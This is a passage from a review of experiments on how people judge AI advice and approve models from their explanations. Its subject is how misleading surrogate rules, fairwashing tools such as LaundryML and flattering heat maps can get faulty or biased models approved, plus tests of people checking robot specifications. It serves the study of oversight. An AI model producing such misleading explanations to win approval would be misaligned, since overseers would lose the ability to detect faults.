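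Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general account, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) describe in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. On this view, overreliance is a choice. People weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the risk of following it blindly. If checking costs c, the advice is wrong with probability p and a mistake costs L, then a check that would catch the mistake is worth making only if

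c < p · L.

An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes the system's advice easier to check. Across five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people engaged with explanations more often when good performance paid more.

By this account, a short rule is not necessarily easy to check. "Stop if a person is ahead" takes two seconds to read, but the safety manager still has to run the robot to find out whether it actually stops. Checking would take less work if the rule came with a recording of every logged situation in which a person was ahead. The formula also helps to explain why an overseer might skip a test that the people in the warehouse would want, since the overseer bears the whole burden of checking (c) while other people bear most of the loss (L).

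Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept a system's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. One required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, attribute the dislike to the extra effort. A company that adopts the approval procedure its overseers prefer might therefore approve more bad controllers.

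People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may still not read the explanation that comes with it. Spillner and colleagues analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation as coloured table cells, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

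In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside the explanation that told participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who were shown it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that these people were not taking the task seriously. Agreement with the AI may be a better explanation. Everyone who was shown the hidden instruction had already given the same answer as the AI, and across the study, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Overseers who already believe that a robot is safe may likewise skim its rules and miss a bad one, even when the developer has disclosed it.

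To find out how people catch an AI's wrong recommendations, Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and guessed occupations from short biographies. Participants overruled the AI because they already had a strong view of the answer, thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong details, or suspected that the AI could not handle that kind of case. All three reasons depend on knowledge that the person brings to the task, so an overseer who has never seen a warehouse robot reverse has little basis for rejecting a rule that seems sensible.

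In the same study, explanations that scored the importance of each detail increased overreliance, while examples reduced it. People who saw examples did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone. But in van der Waa's diabetes experiment, examples were the more persuasive format. Casolin and colleagues tested 274 people and also found that explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, and that no style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone.

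The content of the examples may account for part of this conflict. Van der Waa's examples only ever showed advice that had turned out to be correct. Chen's showed two similar cases with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, so a reader could see the AI get a similar case wrong. If this is the reason, the format of an explanation matters less than whether it can show a failure. A list of rules normally cannot, because it describes what a robot does and leaves out how that turned out. (Chen's sample was small and mostly experienced with machine learning, so the benefit itself needs confirming.)

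### Explanations that do not fit the advice

In the experiments so far, the advice was sometimes wrong but the explanation usually reflected how the system had reached it. Surrogate rules and generated sentences can fail separately from the advice. For *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues made the advice always right and varied the explanation. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The language model GPT-4o wrote short explanations, some of which described features that did not belong to the style it had named. Participants first classified 12 buildings with help and then 6 without it:

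| Help received | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Incorrect explanations led to significantly worse decisions than correct ones while people had help (p = 0.021). The evidence for a difference was weaker in the later stage (p = 0.085). People with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the advice in either stage.

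The drop was small even though participants had descriptions of the three styles and could have noticed that an explanation did not fit. They still gave the AI's recommended answer in 86% of cases, and they happened to be right because the advice was always right. A safety manager who approves a sound robot because of false rules would be lucky in the same way, but might then use it in a situation that the rules wrongly describe as safe.

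Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied both the advice and the explanation. They had 136 people identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six of them. A test beforehand sorted participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Some participants saw written explanations, while others saw the three photographs in the AI's training data that most resembled the bird. These photographs either all showed the species the AI had named or showed other species.

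Some experts saw three photographs as the AI's explanation. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then named the wrong species, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Non-experts were more likely to accept correct advice when the photographs matched it, so a mismatch could also put people off good advice. Both groups seem to have treated agreement between the explanation and the advice as a sign that the advice was right.

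That habit works only if explanations tend to conflict with wrong actions. Suppose the warehouse robot reverses towards a person. If its screen shows the rule "stop if a person is ahead (in the direction of travel)", the conflict reveals the fault. But the rule "otherwise, drive to the goal" fits the action, so the fault looks like normal driving. Software that always finds a rule to match the robot's action would remove a useful warning sign.

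Whether a written explanation fitted the AI's answer made no significant difference to how often experts or non-experts kept a correct answer. Confident wording ("definitely", "clearly") had no detectable effect on reliance compared with cautious wording ("might be", "appears to be"). Rules are closer to text than to photographs, so the result for experts with photographs may not carry over to rules.

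### Doctors advised by a learned treatment policy

The AI Clinician is the closest case to a controller in these experiments. It is a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The policy is a function π(s) = a, but a doctor decides whether to carry out the action.

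Nagendran and colleagues (2023) showed patients' records on a computer to 86 intensive-care doctors, who chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the policy's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The recommendation influenced the doctors' choices, but explaining it did not increase its influence. On average, the fluid dose shifted by 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose unaided when they saw the recommendation alone, and by 85 when they also saw an explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without an explanation.

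This may be due more to the explanation than to the doctors. The explanation listed the five measurements that contributed most to placing the patient in a particular state. A doctor could learn why the patient counted as state s, but not why the policy prescribes dose a in that state. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment also cannot show whether anyone made better decisions, because nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the researchers planted no errors. There was also no relation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice.

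A later experiment did include dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with far too much or too little of a drug. Doctors chose their own doses, saw the recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. That question makes the doctor an overseer of a single action:

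| | Safe recommendation (152 cases) | Unsafe recommendation (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor lets it go ahead** | 71% | 17% |
| **Doctor stops it** | 29% | 83% |

The doctors could clearly tell safe doses from unsafe ones, though they let through about one in six unsafe doses and stopped more than a quarter of the safe ones. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as catches, they caught 92% of the unsafe doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only extreme doses as unsafe, which may make doctors look better at catching errors than they are.

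Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed, but eye-tracking gives a hint. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at an explanation 94 times on average in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. The doctors appear to have noticed a strange dose but not turned to the explanation to find out what had gone wrong.

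In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse also tried to change each doctor's mind, using up to three scripted arguments. Two junior doctors, about 5% of the group, let the unsafe dose go ahead. This small share suggests that people are hard to persuade once they have recognised a danger for themselves. A plausible rule may do more harm when the overseer sees it before forming a view.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also found doctors resisting poor advice, in a larger group. The researchers first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions to make with the system's advice.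 Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation.

Less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to the physician, led to worse choices (42.9%). Sivaraman and colleagues think weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, a bare proposal that an expert can argue with may sometimes be safer than material that guides the expert through a case. The result also shows why an average can mislead an overseer, who could approve a system because it beats doctors overall even if it performs worst on the hardest patients.

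### From one decision to a whole controller

Accepting a system's recommendation is different from approving the system. The doctors in Nagendran's 2023 experiment changed their doses when they saw the policy's advice, but they were not keen to adopt such a system. When asked how likely they were to use one for sepsis, on a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors gave an average of 2.16 and the others 2.55. People can be open to a system's suggestions when they make the final decision, and still refuse to let it act alone. Conversely, an overseer might veto several odd actions but still approve the controller, believing the rest of its behaviour is fine.

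A person judging a single recommendation can look at the case it applies to. The doctors in Festor's study could examine the patient and choose a dose before the AI proposed one, which is probably why an extreme proposal stood out. Someone overseeing a controller has to judge what it will do in situations that nobody has listed. A rule is attractive partly because it is supposed to cover all of them, but if it is false for some, the overseer sees no odd action that would raise suspicion.

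Faults are also far more common in these experiments than they would be in a controller up for approval. The advice was wrong in a third of van der Waa's practice cases and half of Morrison's. If the warehouse robot's fault shows up in one logged situation in a thousand, a manager who vetoes 83% of dangerous actions would have to watch about 1,200 situations, on average, to catch it once. Even a manager who judges single actions well could therefore approve the robot without ever seeing the dangerous action.

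Van der Waa's participants also judged the system as a whole by estimating how often it was right. Their average estimates were almost the same in both experiments, although the system was always right in the first and right only 66.7% of the time in the second. The average was 75.2% in the first experiment, where participants had no feedback, and 74.8% in the second, where they had seen the system fail in practice.

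## Experiments on approving a whole model from its explanation

In a few experiments, people decide whether a model is fit to use, as an overseer must. The models are classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "risky" and "not risky" and take no actions themselves. The experiment closest to the safety manager's decision concerns bail. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that most law students would refuse to deploy and produced rules for it that left out what the students objected to. They then asked students who saw only the rules whether they would deploy the model.

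### Rules that match a model perfectly and still mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani first proved that misleading rules can exist even when they match the model in every case. They divide a model's inputs into features people expect it to use, features people think it must not use, and features people don't mind it using or ignoring. They assume that people accept a set of rules if it names the expected features, leaves out the prohibited ones and matches the model often enough.

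The proof needs only two features, an expected one (x₁) and a prohibited one (x₂). Suppose that x₁ varies from case to case along a bell curve centred on zero, and that x₂ always has the same value as x₁. The model looks only at the prohibited feature:

B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The rules mention only the expected feature:

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, E and B always give the same answer, so fidelity is 100%. But someone who would reject the model after reading it would accept the rules. The warehouse network is an example, because the rules test for a person ahead (x₁) while the network responds to a high-visibility vest (x₂).

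Two features are rarely identical in real data, so a second theorem covers the approximate case. Misleading rules exist if

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

All four quantities are shares of cases:

- ε₊ is the largest mismatch between rules and model that people will tolerate.
- L is the mismatch of the best possible rules, which may name any feature.
- ε_R is how often the model differs from its closest acceptable substitute, meaning a model that uses the expected features and none of the prohibited ones. It is small if other features give the prohibited ones away, as a postcode can give away race.
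- ε_A is the extra mismatch that comes from describing this substitute without naming prohibited features. It should be near zero, since the substitute doesn't use them.

The proof adds up disagreements. If one program differs from a second in 1% of cases, and the second differs from a third in 2%, the first and third differ in at most 3%. The best unrestricted rules differ from the model in a fraction L of cases, so they differ from the substitute in at most L + ε_R. Some rules that avoid the prohibited features differ from the substitute in at most L + ε_R + ε_A. The substitute itself differs from the model in at most ε_R, so these rules differ from the model in at most L + 2ε_R + ε_A. If L is 1%, ε_R is 1.5% and ε_A is 0.5%, some acceptable-looking rules differ from the model in at most 4.5% of cases, which is within a 5% tolerance.

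The condition also suggests a defence, because ε_R depends on which cases the data contain. If the safety manager adds cases where people walk about without vests, a network that responds to vests will often differ from any substitute that responds to people, so rules that hide the network's reliance on vests will fit it badly.

### The bail experiment

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant may go free until trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each and a label for whether the person had fled or committed a new crime. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use or leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

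The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two expected features. It was right about 83% of the time, and people could read it because it consisted of nested if-then rules. One rule classed African American men who paid no rent as risky. Software then produced three sets of surrogate rules for this model, under different instructions about which features to name. A rule in the most flattering set classed defendants as risky if they were charged with a misdemeanour, had more than one earlier arrest and had spent time in jail before.

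In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, chosen at random, along with its fidelity. They were asked whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy | Likely count | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 | 0–41% |
| Rules naming race, gender and the expected features | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
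| Rules naming none of these | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Rules naming only the expected features | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 | 52–100% |

The paper gives percentages rather than counts, so the counts in the table are the ones that best fit those percentages, although they add up to 40. The ranges are rough confidence intervals based on these counts.

Even with such small groups, the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. If leaving out race and gender had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 1 of 11 and 7 of 10 would arise less than 1% of the time, and one as large as that between 1 of 11 and 8 of 9 about 0.1% of the time. But chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 70% and 88% more than half the time, so there is little evidence that naming the expected features made the rules more persuasive. Lakkaraju and Bastani also report that the most flattering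 rules made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but this ratio depends on the one person in the group of 11 who approved it. If two of the 11 had approved it, the ratio would have been about five.

Fidelity could not help the students tell the three sets of rules apart, since it was between 97% and 99% for all of them. A warning that the rules showed only correlations, not causes, did not prevent the approvals either. But the set that named race and gender led to about as few approvals as the model itself, so surrogate rules did expose the fault when they summarized the model accurately.

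Approving the model might have been reasonable if the rules the students read had been true, so those who approved it were not necessarily careless. The experiment shows that people act on the content of rules, and that somebody who controls that content can therefore get a model wrongly approved.

The design probably widened the gap, because the same students had earlier marked the features that a model must not use, which may have primed them to look for race and gender. Two missing comparisons matter more. No group decided without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether flattering rules raised approval above what it would have been with, say, an accuracy figure alone. Nobody judged a sound model either, so it is unknown whether the students would have approved one at the same rate after reading similar rules, or at a much higher rate.

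In a follow-up, six students who had not taken part in the main experiment could explore different explanations of the same model. They could ask, for example, how it made predictions for defendants of different races, and the software would show them rules organised by race. One of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but one in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 64%, and students were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. The six also knew to ask about race, because it was at the top of their own list of objections. A safety manager who had never thought about reversing might never ask the software about it.

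### Picking the rules that look best

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave a name to the practice of making an unfair model look fair. They imagine a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor surrogate rules instead of the model. To show that this is feasible, they wrote a program called LaundryML. It searches for rule lists, in which the first rule that applies decides the case, and tries to minimise

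(1 − β) · mismatch + β · unfairness + λ · length.

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in how often they receive a favourable prediction. The setting β determines how much weight apparent fairness gets relative to fidelity, and λ penalises long lists. The program produces many candidates, and the company can pick whichever suits it.

Aïvodji and colleagues studied a model that predicted incomes and had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a rule list that matched the model 90.8% of the time but had a gap of only 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, they cut the apparent gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but the rules matched that model only 74.8% of the time, which ought to make an auditor suspicious. Explaining single decisions was easier. For every woman they considered whom the income model had rejected, they could find rules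 that gave the same outcome and showed no gap among similar people.

They noticed that the flattering rules fitted slightly less well for people outside the group that the company had to answer to, which might have exposed the deception. A larger follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), used four datasets and several kinds of model, and found that this difference would not expose it. Flattering explanations fitted new people about as well as the original group, and even fitted other models trained for the same task. Simple formulas could halve the apparent unfairness with fidelity above 90% on two of the datasets, above 96% on a third and above 81% on the fourth, which concerned reoffending.

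These results show what a dishonest developer could do, but they don't show how often the trick would work, because no human auditor took part. An honest developer can also do a mild version of it unintentionally, for example by running rule-extraction software ten times and submitting the most sensible-looking result, which means choosing the rules partly for their plausibility.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among explanations that match a model about equally well. An overseer could similarly ask for the most alarming rules that fit the logs as well as the submitted ones. If, under one of those rules, the warehouse robot does not stop for people when it reverses, the safety manager knows to test that behavior.

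Nobody seems to have repeated the bail experiment, but later studies have looked at similar faults. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares models that use a protected feature, such as gender, with models that use a proxy, a feature that correlates with it. Explanations helped people notice unfairness only when the model used the protected feature directly. This fits the bail result, where people rejected the model when they could see the objectionable features and mostly approved it when they couldn't.

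Explanations also made people's own decisions follow the models' biases more closely, whether or not they had noticed the biases. Telling people about a bias helped them recognise it when it worked through a proxy, especially if they also had explanations. The study recommends disclosing both the bias and the correlation behind it. For the robot, that would mean telling the manager that the network may be responding to vests and that everyone in the logs wore one.

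People also follow disclosures that are false. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose between a fair investment model and one whose returns differed for men and women. Without a warning, 38.0% chose the fair model. If a label called the biased model unfair, 54.2% chose the fair one, but if the researchers attached the warning to the fair model, only 25.4% did. The false label moved people almost as far as the true one. (Choosing the biased model was not always a mistake about the facts, since some people may simply not have minded the bias.)

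Material that explains little about how a model decides may also lead people to support it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested this with a discriminatory model that predicted bar exam results. One group of 28 people saw basic information about where the model came from, a candidate's profile and the model's decision. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group of 28 saw further material. The paper concludes that such material leads to unjustified support, but it measured agreement with the model's decisions, which is weaker support than approving the model for use.

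### Faults that people have to recognise for themselves

A fault can arise by accident, and the overseer may not have been told what it looks like. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The classifiers distinguished ten dog breeds. Testers saw photographs with the model's answers and heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to the answer. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

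One model was sound. Others had an obvious fault, such as training on random labels, and gave wrong answers. Another had learned to recognise backgrounds. In its training photographs, every beagle stood in a canyon and every chihuahua in front of a blue sky. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so most of its answers would have looked right, and the problem was visible only in the heat maps.

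Testers firmly rejected the models that gave wrong answers, and said that they did so because of the answers rather than the heat maps. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said that its heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended selling it. The average ratings depended heavily on which method had produced the heat maps:

| Heat-map method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
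|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, people could tell the models apart fairly well, but with Integrated Gradients they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. An overseer could therefore reject faulty robots when shown one kind of explanation and sound robots when shown another, while feeling equally well informed in both cases. The bail experiment could not have revealed this problem because it had no sound model.

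Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the answers because they know what dogs look like. Testers who could not judge the answers might lean more on the explanations. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so the ratings cannot show whether heat maps were better than nothing.

The team filled this gap in a later experiment with 200 people. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, again used dog classifiers and the five-point scale. The faulty models relied on a signal that the researchers had added to the training photographs, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They told some participants about the possible signals and left the rest to find out for themselves. Some people saw only the models' answers. Others also saw heat maps, scores for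 how much an answer depended on a named concept, or the training photographs that had influenced the answer most. These are the median ratings:

| Help received | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

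Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people who had not been told what to look for, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Even among people who had been told, only the concept scores led to a rejection. Unlike most explanations, concept scores require the user to name the concept, so a person who knows about the tag can check for it directly.

The table also contains evidence against the idea that explanations generally encourage wrongful approval. Among people who had been told nothing, those who saw only answers rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one, while those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated it a point lower. These explanations seem to have made people somewhat better at telling the models apart, and they did not make the faulty model more attractive.

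Being told about the fault may have helped less than it seems. Among people with concept scores, it went with a rating one point lower for the faulty model, but also one point lower for the sound model. That looks more like general caution than sharper judgment. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the matter, and with 16 combinations of help, model and forewarning, some odd results are likely. (People who had been warned but saw only answers preferred the faulty model.)

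Heat maps can also cause wrongful rejections. In the same paper, the researchers compared heat maps without using human judges. The maps often highlighted the added signal even when the model did not rely on it, which might lead a cautious overseer to reject a sound model for a fault it doesn't have.

Explanations may contain more evidence of a fault than people can see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each kind of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, then taught the classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty. The classifier was right between 71% and 89% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Influential training pictures, which had done little to help people, helped the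 classifier most.

Cardozo and colleagues suggest that new tools should make this hidden information usable. However, their classifier was trained on dozens of labelled models with the same fault, an advantage an overseer doesn't have. Similar software could check a warehouse robot for known faults, but it may miss faults it wasn't trained to detect.

### Explanations that expose a bad model

The best-known success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. The classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

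The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs again, with the parts that had mattered most to each answer, and answered the same questions:

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

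In this experiment, the explanations reduced wrongful approval. The students' answers about snow suggest that this was because the explanation showed the fault in a form they recognised at once, much as the rules that named race and gender did in the bail experiment. The experiment did not include a sound model for comparison, so the students might have become more suspicious of any model after a second look. Their answers about snow make it unlikely that such suspicion explains the whole reduction.

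A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues deals with that objection by making people choose between two models. Both sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One had learned from newsgroup posts in their original form and relied on accidental clues, such as authors' names. The other had learned after the researchers removed many of these clues:

| | Accuracy on the newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
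|---|---|---|
| Model that used accidental clues | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned model | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse model scored higher on the usual accuracy test. In each version of the experiment, 100 people recruited online saw both models' explanations of six texts side by side. Each explanation listed up to six important words. In every version, most people correctly chose the cleaned model as the one that would do better in the real world.

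This is some of the best evidence that explanations can improve sensitivity. Participants had to choose between two models, so a general tendency to approve cannot explain the result. The fault was also easy to recognise, since it takes no expertise to see that an author's name is a poor sign of a text's subject. Overseers could similarly ask for two versions of a controller and compare their rules, although they usually receive only one.

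People did better when software selected six texts that covered many of the important words than when it selected texts at random. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers make explanations look more useful than they would be in practice if they show people only cases that contain the fault. Idahl and colleagues trained a model to judge film reviews after removing every negative review that contained the word "movie". The model treated "movie" as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. But the word appeared in fewer than 3.3% of reviews, so someone who read explanations for six random reviews would have at least an 80% chance of never seeing the fault.

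In the husky experiment, both mistakes were among the ten photographs. A safety manager has no such guarantee.

### From classifiers to controllers

Many people would object to a bail model that used race, even if another feature would have led to the same prediction. Rules can match all of the model's predictions without revealing that it uses race. The overseer of a robot cares mainly about what the robot does, not why it does it. If the rules matched the robot's behavior in every situation it would ever meet, it would hardly matter whether the robot stopped for people or for vests. The proof about perfect fidelity is therefore less alarming for controllers, but only if the logs cover the conditions in which the robot will work.

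Small mismatches between the rules and the model matter more when the model is a controller, because one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run. A bail model's prediction for one defendant does not determine who comes next, but a robot that fails to brake where the rules predict it will may enter situations that are not in the logs.

A controller's fault may also be harder to see. The law students only had to notice the words "race" and "gender", and anyone can notice snow. The reversing robot's fault is an omission. Its three rules include everything a manager would expect, such as people, obstacles and the goal, and nothing objectionable. They are acceptable by the standard in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, which depends only on the named features and the fidelity. The bail experiment may understate the danger of omissions, because people had strong views about exactly what the rules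 left out. Managers who weren't worried about reversing would have even less reason to notice that it was missing from the rules.

Overseers of controllers, however, can often test the model on cases of their own choosing, which the participants in these experiments could not do. Even the six law students who could ask questions received more rules in reply. An auditor who can feed cases to an income model can measure the gap between men and women directly, without relying on the company's rule list. The 70% and 88% approval rates therefore apply most directly to overseers who get only the developer's rules.

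The decisions were also easier than real ones. No participant faced consequences for a bad approval or had to explain a refusal to an employer. Those who rated dog classifiers could choose 3 out of 5, while an overseer has to approve or reject the model. If half of the people who chose 3 had approved when forced to decide, participants would have approved the faulty models fairly often.

Only the bail experiment used if-then rules to describe a whole model, and those rules either showed the fault plainly or hid it completely. A controller's rules can also contain a fault that is stated but hard to recognise, such as two conditions that together allow a collision. People have to reason about the rules to find such a fault, so researchers have also tested how well people check logic rules for robots.

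## Experiments on judging whether a robot's rules are safe

In two experiments, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people could find faults that are visible in a robot's rules but take some reasoning to notice. Participants read rules that a simulated robot was certain to obey and decided whether it could still lose a simple game. Anyone who approved a bad set of rules had missed a fault in what they had read.

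### "Always" and "eventually"

The rules in these experiments are specifications, which set conditions for the robot's whole path rather than naming an action for each situation. A planning program may choose any path that meets them. Engineers can write specifications by hand or have a language model translate them from ordinary sentences, according to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Software can also learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour.

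Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for such conditions. Its building blocks are comparisons, such as "the distance to the nearest opponent is more than one square", and its operators fix when a comparison must hold. Two of them matter here:

- **G[a,b]**, read as "always", is true if the condition holds at every step from a to b.
- **F[a,b]**, read as "eventually", is true if the condition holds at one or more steps from a to b.

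An invented example can use the game from Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*. A robot moves around a grid on which its opponents stand still. It wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Suppose that its specification is

G[0,30](distance to nearest opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,40](distance to goal = 0),

where ∧ means "and". In words, the robot must stay more than one square from opponents during steps 0 to 30, and reach the goal at some step from 0 to 40.

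Many paths obey this specification and win, such as one that avoids opponents and arrives after 12 or 20 steps. But a robot that arrives after 35 steps can also obey it and still lose, because the game ends after step 30. Changing the 40 to 30 would fix the fault.

A specification is valid only if every path that satisfies it wins. One losing path is enough to refute it, but however many winning paths people find, they may have missed a losing one.

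The warehouse robot could have a similar fault. The rule "Stay a metre away from people for the first minute, and deliver the parcel within ten minutes" sounds careful because it mentions people, a distance and a deadline, but it permits the robot to run into somebody in the second minute.

### A leaning towards "valid"

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 adults. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited experts in formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and check software. Each person judged 30 cases out of a possible 60. A case showed the starting map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants could give three answers:

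- The specification is valid, so blue always wins.
- It is invalid because no path can obey it.
- It is invalid because blue can obey it and lose.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Random guessing would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would score 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid. The gap between 45% and 50% could be due to chance, since the data fit a true average anywhere from about 40% to 50%. Participants did no better than always answering "valid" even though they had completed a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

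The scoring was stricter than an approval decision would be. Someone who rightly rejected a specification but chose the wrong reason apparently got no credit, but a safety manager who rejects an unsafe robot keeps it out of the warehouse even if the reason is wrong.

People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but usually misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose. The differences between right and wrong answers were significant and large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to answer "valid" whatever the truth. Some of the wrong answers may have been "no path can obey it", which also rejects the specification, so these results do not give an exact rate of wrongful approval.

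Siu and colleagues offer two explanations. Negative statements take longer to process than positive ones, and people tend to avoid the effort. People may also stop looking once they have found one way for blue to win. With the invented specification, a participant who pictured the 12-step path would see the robot keep its distance, reach the goal and win, and would have no obvious reason to picture a slow robot too.

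This bias would be harder to notice at work than in the laboratory. If nine out of ten specifications that reach an overseer are valid, approving all of them is right 90% of the time, so accuracy must be corrected for the bias to measure skill at telling valid specifications from invalid ones. Participants in the experiment had no idea how many specifications were valid, whereas overseers usually have some idea from experience. Siu and colleagues leave open whether this would weaken or strengthen the bias.

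### Plain words did not help

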